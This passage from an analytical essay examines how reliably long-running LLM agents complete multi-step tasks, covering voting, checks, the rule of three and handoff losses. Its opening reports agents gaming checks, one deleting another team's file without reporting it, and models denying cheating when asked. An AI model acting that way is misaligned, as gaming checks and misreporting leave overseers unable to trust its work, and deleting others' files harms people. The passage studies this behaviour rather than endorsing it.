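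Reward hacking is harder to contain than honest mistakes, because an agent that aims its output at the check can pass far more often than honest mistakes would. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The cheating rate ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent.

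To see what such rates would do to a check, suppose that an agent cheats in a given share of attempts and that every cheat is wrong but passes. In the remaining attempts, it is right 90 per cent of the time and faces the checker from the first example:

| Share of attempts in which the agent cheats | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 8.0% | 9.4% |
| 62.8% | 66% |

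Even the lowest measured rate of cheating more than doubles the error rate, and adding checks with the same loophole would not lower it. The measured rates show that the same check can be adequate for one model and almost useless for another. They do not predict how often models would cheat in ordinary work, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating and a real check would catch some of it.

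Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### What a strong check replaces

A strong check changes all six conditions of the threshold argument, though it removes only some of them:

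| Condition for voting | With a strong check |
|---|---|
| One correct output | Any number of right outputs will do, but something must still define "right" |
| A small set of outputs | Unnecessary, because outputs need not match |
| Fault rate bounded in every state | The generator must sometimes be right; the check must rarely pass wrong outputs at any step |
| Copies do not fail together | Samples may share mistakes, but the check must not share them |
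| No opponent | Still needed, unless the check has no loophole to exploit |
| A good restoring organ | The check takes over this role, so reliability depends on it |

A check that has to protect every step separately must let through very few errors. If the generator is right 90 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps requires a check that passes at most about one in two million wrong outputs. Few test suites come close to that, and a few thousand examples are not enough to measure such a low rate.

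Where only the final result matters, a designer can instead put the strongest check at the end, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The required reliability then no longer depends on the number of steps. The steps still have to be good enough for the agent to reach a passing result with the resources available, and weaker checks along the way can help. A final check cannot protect a million separate payments, because each one takes effect before the check could run.

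## What a long error-free run shows

The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution, so a program can compare each of MAKER's 1,048,575 moves with the right one. That comparison settles whether the run was free of errors. It does not settle whether MAKER would succeed again, or whether agents can complete other long tasks without errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that their system could in principle go far beyond a million steps, and that the approach may work for problems on the scale of whole organisations. Each of these claims needs different evidence:

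| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This run had no errors | A comparison of every move with the known solution |
| Runs on this puzzle will usually have no errors | Dozens of repeated runs, or good measurements of how often each kind of step fails |
| Runs of any length, on tasks in general, can be free of errors | A reason to believe that votes or checks can correct every step, including kinds of steps that nobody has tested |

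### One success in one attempt

The run is one success in one attempt, so it is weak evidence that MAKER usually succeeds. At 95 per cent confidence, it shows only that the chance of a clean run is at least 5 per cent, because if the chance were lower, a first attempt would be clean less than one time in twenty.

Counting steps instead of runs may seem to give much stronger evidence, but it leads to the same answer. Let q be the probability that a step is still wrong after the vote. If steps fail independently, n steps in a row are all right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e to the power −nq. This falls to 5 per cent when nq is about 3, so after n steps without an error the upper limit on q is

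q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For MAKER's run, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁶, or one error in 350,000 steps. At that rate, runs of the same length would average three errors, and 5 per cent of them would have none.

The limit depends on the steps failing independently. Suppose a hosting service used a damaged version of the model in one week out of five, and every run in those weeks failed. A single run would probably take place in one of the other weeks, and its million correct steps would not reveal the problem. Applying the limit to a longer run also requires assuming that the additional steps are like the ones already tested.

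The following table compares the 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate, calculated from the error-free run, with the rate MAKER's formula predicts. The formula uses a lead of three votes and the measured rate of about one error per thousand replies.

| Length of the run | Lowest success rate still possible | Success rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 97% | 99.999% |
| 100,000 steps | 75% | 99.99% |
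| 1,048,575 steps | 5% | 99.9% |
| 10 million steps | about 4 in 10 trillion | 99% |
| 1 billion steps | practically 0 | 37% |

The clean run is compatible with near-certain failure at ten million steps, so confidence in longer runs comes almost entirely from the error model behind the formula. Without that model, the run supports a 95 per cent success rate only for tasks of up to about 18,000 steps. To support the same rate for the whole puzzle, MAKER would have to complete it 59 times in a row.

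Meyerson and colleagues also recorded how each vote went, which gives them more evidence than the error-free result alone. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as their theory predicts. The run would also have had no errors under a weaker rule, in which the first answer to receive three votes wins. A second attempt with the same model would probably succeed too, because it would face exactly the same moves and very few of the votes on them were close.

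The voting record is less informative about a run of ten million steps. If moves as hard as the one that took 18 votes occur about once in a million steps, such a run would contain about ten of them, and it would probably fail if the most common answer to even one of them were wrong.

### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that may fail in at most one of a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so one copy would have to run for 1.1 million years, on average, before a tester saw a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

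Repairing each bug as it appears does not shorten the test enough. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy seems to offer a way round the long test, but the calculation depends on the programs failing independently. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million, a rate a tester can measure, and the system fails when at least two fail on the same input. If the programs fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, its chance of failing in any hour is then about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli can say only that the hourly chance is between zero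 and about 1 per cent.

Tests can't confirm independence at such low failure rates either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in three billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300. They conclude that experiments can show that programs are dependent, if the dependence is strong enough, but can never show that they are independent enough for extreme reliability. The same limit applies to MAKER's test on 10,000 moves, which found no move that was wrong twice.

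Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that one can claim only relatively modest levels of reliability with scientific justification. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

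Systems that receive few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input per month needs 16 days. The tester must also be able to tell quickly whether each output is right.

MAKER's puzzle fits this exception well. Every correct move is known in advance, so a tester can send huge numbers of moves to the model at once and have a program mark the replies. Fifty-nine full runs would take at least 186 million model calls, which is expensive but possible. A comparable test of a software-repair agent would require someone to judge about 60 million steps of many different kinds.

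### Evidence from steps, theorems and similar systems

A tester can look for the steps most likely to fail instead of waiting for failures in long runs. *LEAD* did this for Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution has 195 moves, and the model attempted each move 50 times. If all 50 attempts at a move are right, the rule of three puts the error rate for that move below 6 per cent, which is low enough for voting to work well. Voting will fail at any move where most attempts are wrong.

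Testing every move in this way took about 10,000 samples, and would take 52 million for MAKER's run. A tester could avoid most of these samples by sorting the moves into kinds and testing a few of each, but would need to know what makes a move hard. Meyerson and colleagues could not see why a few of their moves were harder than the rest. *LEAD* also found that different models fail on largely different moves, so a tester would have to repeat the search for each model.

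A theorem can replace extrapolation if its assumptions hold. If the margin is at least 0.5 at every state and each state has only one possible wrong output, Zhao and colleagues' bound shows that 135 samples per step are enough for a 95 per cent chance of completing a million steps, and 153 are enough for ten million. The hard part is showing that the margin is that large everywhere, including at kinds of steps no test has covered.

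Results from similar systems can also support a model of errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on writing out the first moves for a ten-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in a single reply. The disks had random labels so the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, along a curve that fitted an accumulation of small random errors. The same kind of curve fitted a different task, finding the largest sum of numbers from a list when no two could be neighbours.

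Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, went further and predicted the results of longer runs from measurements of their parts. The task was to reconcile a ledger, one transaction per step. They measured how a single agent's errors grew with its context, and how much accuracy fell when one agent handed over to another. From these measurements they predicted how often a chain of agents, each handling five steps, would succeed on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 steps. All the predictions were within 9 percentage points of the actual success rates.

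That is a good forecast for 100 steps, but we can learn little from it about a million. A gap of 9 points at 100 steps could come from an additional error rate of about one in a thousand per step, which would ruin any run of a million steps. Butler and Finelli argue that software models in general have the same problem, because a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at extremely low ones, and experiments cannot settle whether it is.

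### When nobody supplies the plan

All the runs described so far followed steps laid out in advance. MAKER came closest to finding its own steps in the multiplication test, where it did better than a single agent. But it split problems in two only down to a depth of five, so each multiplication broke into a few dozen pieces at most, compared with a million steps in the main run. If a larger job required 100 six-digit multiplications, then at the 95 per cent success rate MAKER reached, it would get all of them right only 0.6 per cent of the time.

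Voting on each move of Checkers Jumping stopped being reliable for OpenAI's o4-mini once a solution had more than 143 moves, even with the plan in the prompt. A million uniform steps can be easier than 200 uneven ones, so the number of steps in an error-free run is a poor guide to how well voting will work on another task.

*LEAD* extended o4-mini's range to 195 moves by using more context on difficult moves. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model worked out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the program counted votes from these longer attempts. Looking ahead can expose a wrong move that leads to a contradiction a few moves later. But if the first votes all agree on a wrong move, the program accepts it without looking ahead.

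Agents that make their own plans also have to tell one another what they have found and what to do next. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* measured how much of this information gets lost. In 550 cases where a research agent's search returned one result, the agent mentioned it in its next turn 57 per cent of the time. When a search returned ten results, the agent mentioned about a third of them. These figures overstate the loss, since the agent had no use for some of the results.

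The same paper estimates that about one brief in sixteen from one agent to another leads to work that misses the point. If every such brief ruined the task, a task with eleven briefs would fail about half the time. The estimate comes from 1,012 annotated traces but depends largely on one agent system, the only one with enough variation in the number of briefs. It is probably also too pessimistic, because failing runs tend to produce extra briefs, and an agent that misunderstands its brief often still returns something useful.

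Voting on single steps does not detect omissions or bad instructions. Suppose a summary leaves out that a supplier has changed its bank details. Every sample at the next step reads the same summary, so all of them may agree on the old account, which is the right answer given their prompt. In Anchan and Sen's model, a million-step task requires a handover loss rate of about one in a million per step, however good the voting is. MAKER avoids these losses because a position of twenty disks is short enough to pass on in full.

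Dividing work among more agents has mixed effects even when the structure of the task is known. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested this on 40 invented sales between companies or to consumers, with five runs of each. Every case required five decisions, from classifying the goods to deciding whether the seller or the buyer must account for the tax. A program passed the decisions from one worker to the next and checked their format. In a second test, Santos replaced one decision with a false one in the correct format:

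| Who makes the decisions | Cases right | Cases right after one false decision |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent without the surrounding program | 75.5% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 31.0% |

Two or three workers did best in the ordinary test, but none of the main planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Dividing the work also changed where errors began. In 30 of its 49 failures, the single agent first went wrong when it chose which country's tax rules applied. With five workers, 39 of 46 failures began at the last decision, where one worker combined records that others had written.

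The false decision did more damage when several workers shared the task, because later workers treated a correctly formatted record as fact. The single agent did better partly because of the pilot's design, which inserted the false decision after the agent had made its others. The pilot did not use voting, but agents voting at a later step would have seen the same false record. Even the best arrangement got 17 per cent of cases wrong on tasks with only five decisions.

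### The length at which half of all runs fail

Let f be the share of steps that voting cannot correct, because the modal answer is wrong or the prompt lacks something essential. If such steps occur at random, a run of s steps succeeds with a probability of at most (1 − f)ˢ, which equals one half when

s = ln 2 / −ln(1 − f) ≈ 0.69/f

This is the half-success length. For a 95 per cent chance of success, the run has to be about 14 times shorter:

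| Steps beyond voting | Half of runs succeed at | 95% of runs succeed at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 steps | 51 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 steps | 510 steps |
| 1 in 350,000 (the limit from MAKER's run) | 240,000 steps | 18,000 steps |
| 1 in 20 million | 14 million steps | 1 million steps |

A better model or a better check lengthens runs by lowering f. If a new model gives a wrong modal answer on half as many steps, runs can be twice as long. If a check catches nine out of ten of the errors that voting misses, and the agent can then correct them, runs can be ten times as long.

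In a threshold theorem, a builder can reach any length with the same noisy parts by adding copies. For a language-model agent, more votes do not reduce f, so each increase in length requires a better model, a better check or a clearer prompt. Length has no fixed ceiling, because developers can keep improving all three. At an f of one in a billion, a million-step run would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, and the remaining limit on length would matter to few users. On a narrow task f may be exactly zero, but testing cannot distinguish zero from a very small number.

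### Tasks that tolerate errors

The half-success length above applies to tasks that a single error can ruin, but many tasks can withstand more errors. If a task fails only after more than ten uncorrected errors, half of the runs succeed when the average number of such errors is about 10.7. The half-success length is then 10.7/f, about 15 times as long.

If a task tolerates a certain share of errors, making it longer need not make it harder to complete successfully. Suppose an agent copies a million addresses and gets one in 10,000 wrong, so about 100 are wrong. If the client accepts up to one wrong address in 1,000, the job will almost certainly pass, and a longer job would be even more likely to. Von Neumann's bundles work on the same principle, since a bundle still carries its signal when up to 7 per cent of its lines are wrong.

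People who use coding agents seem to accept many errors along the way. In the sessions that *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* examined, 4.9 per cent of tool calls by OpenAI's Codex returned an error, and the median session contained 40 tool results. If each call had the same independent chance of error, about 13 per cent of sessions of that length would have none. Most of these errors are harmless because the agent sees the error message and tries something else. According to the paper, even a wrong fact that stays in the context usually does not make the task fail.

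A task can tolerate more errors when each one affects only one part of the work. If an agent is addressing letters, a wrong address affects one letter, but a wrong assumption about how addresses are written can spoil every letter that follows.
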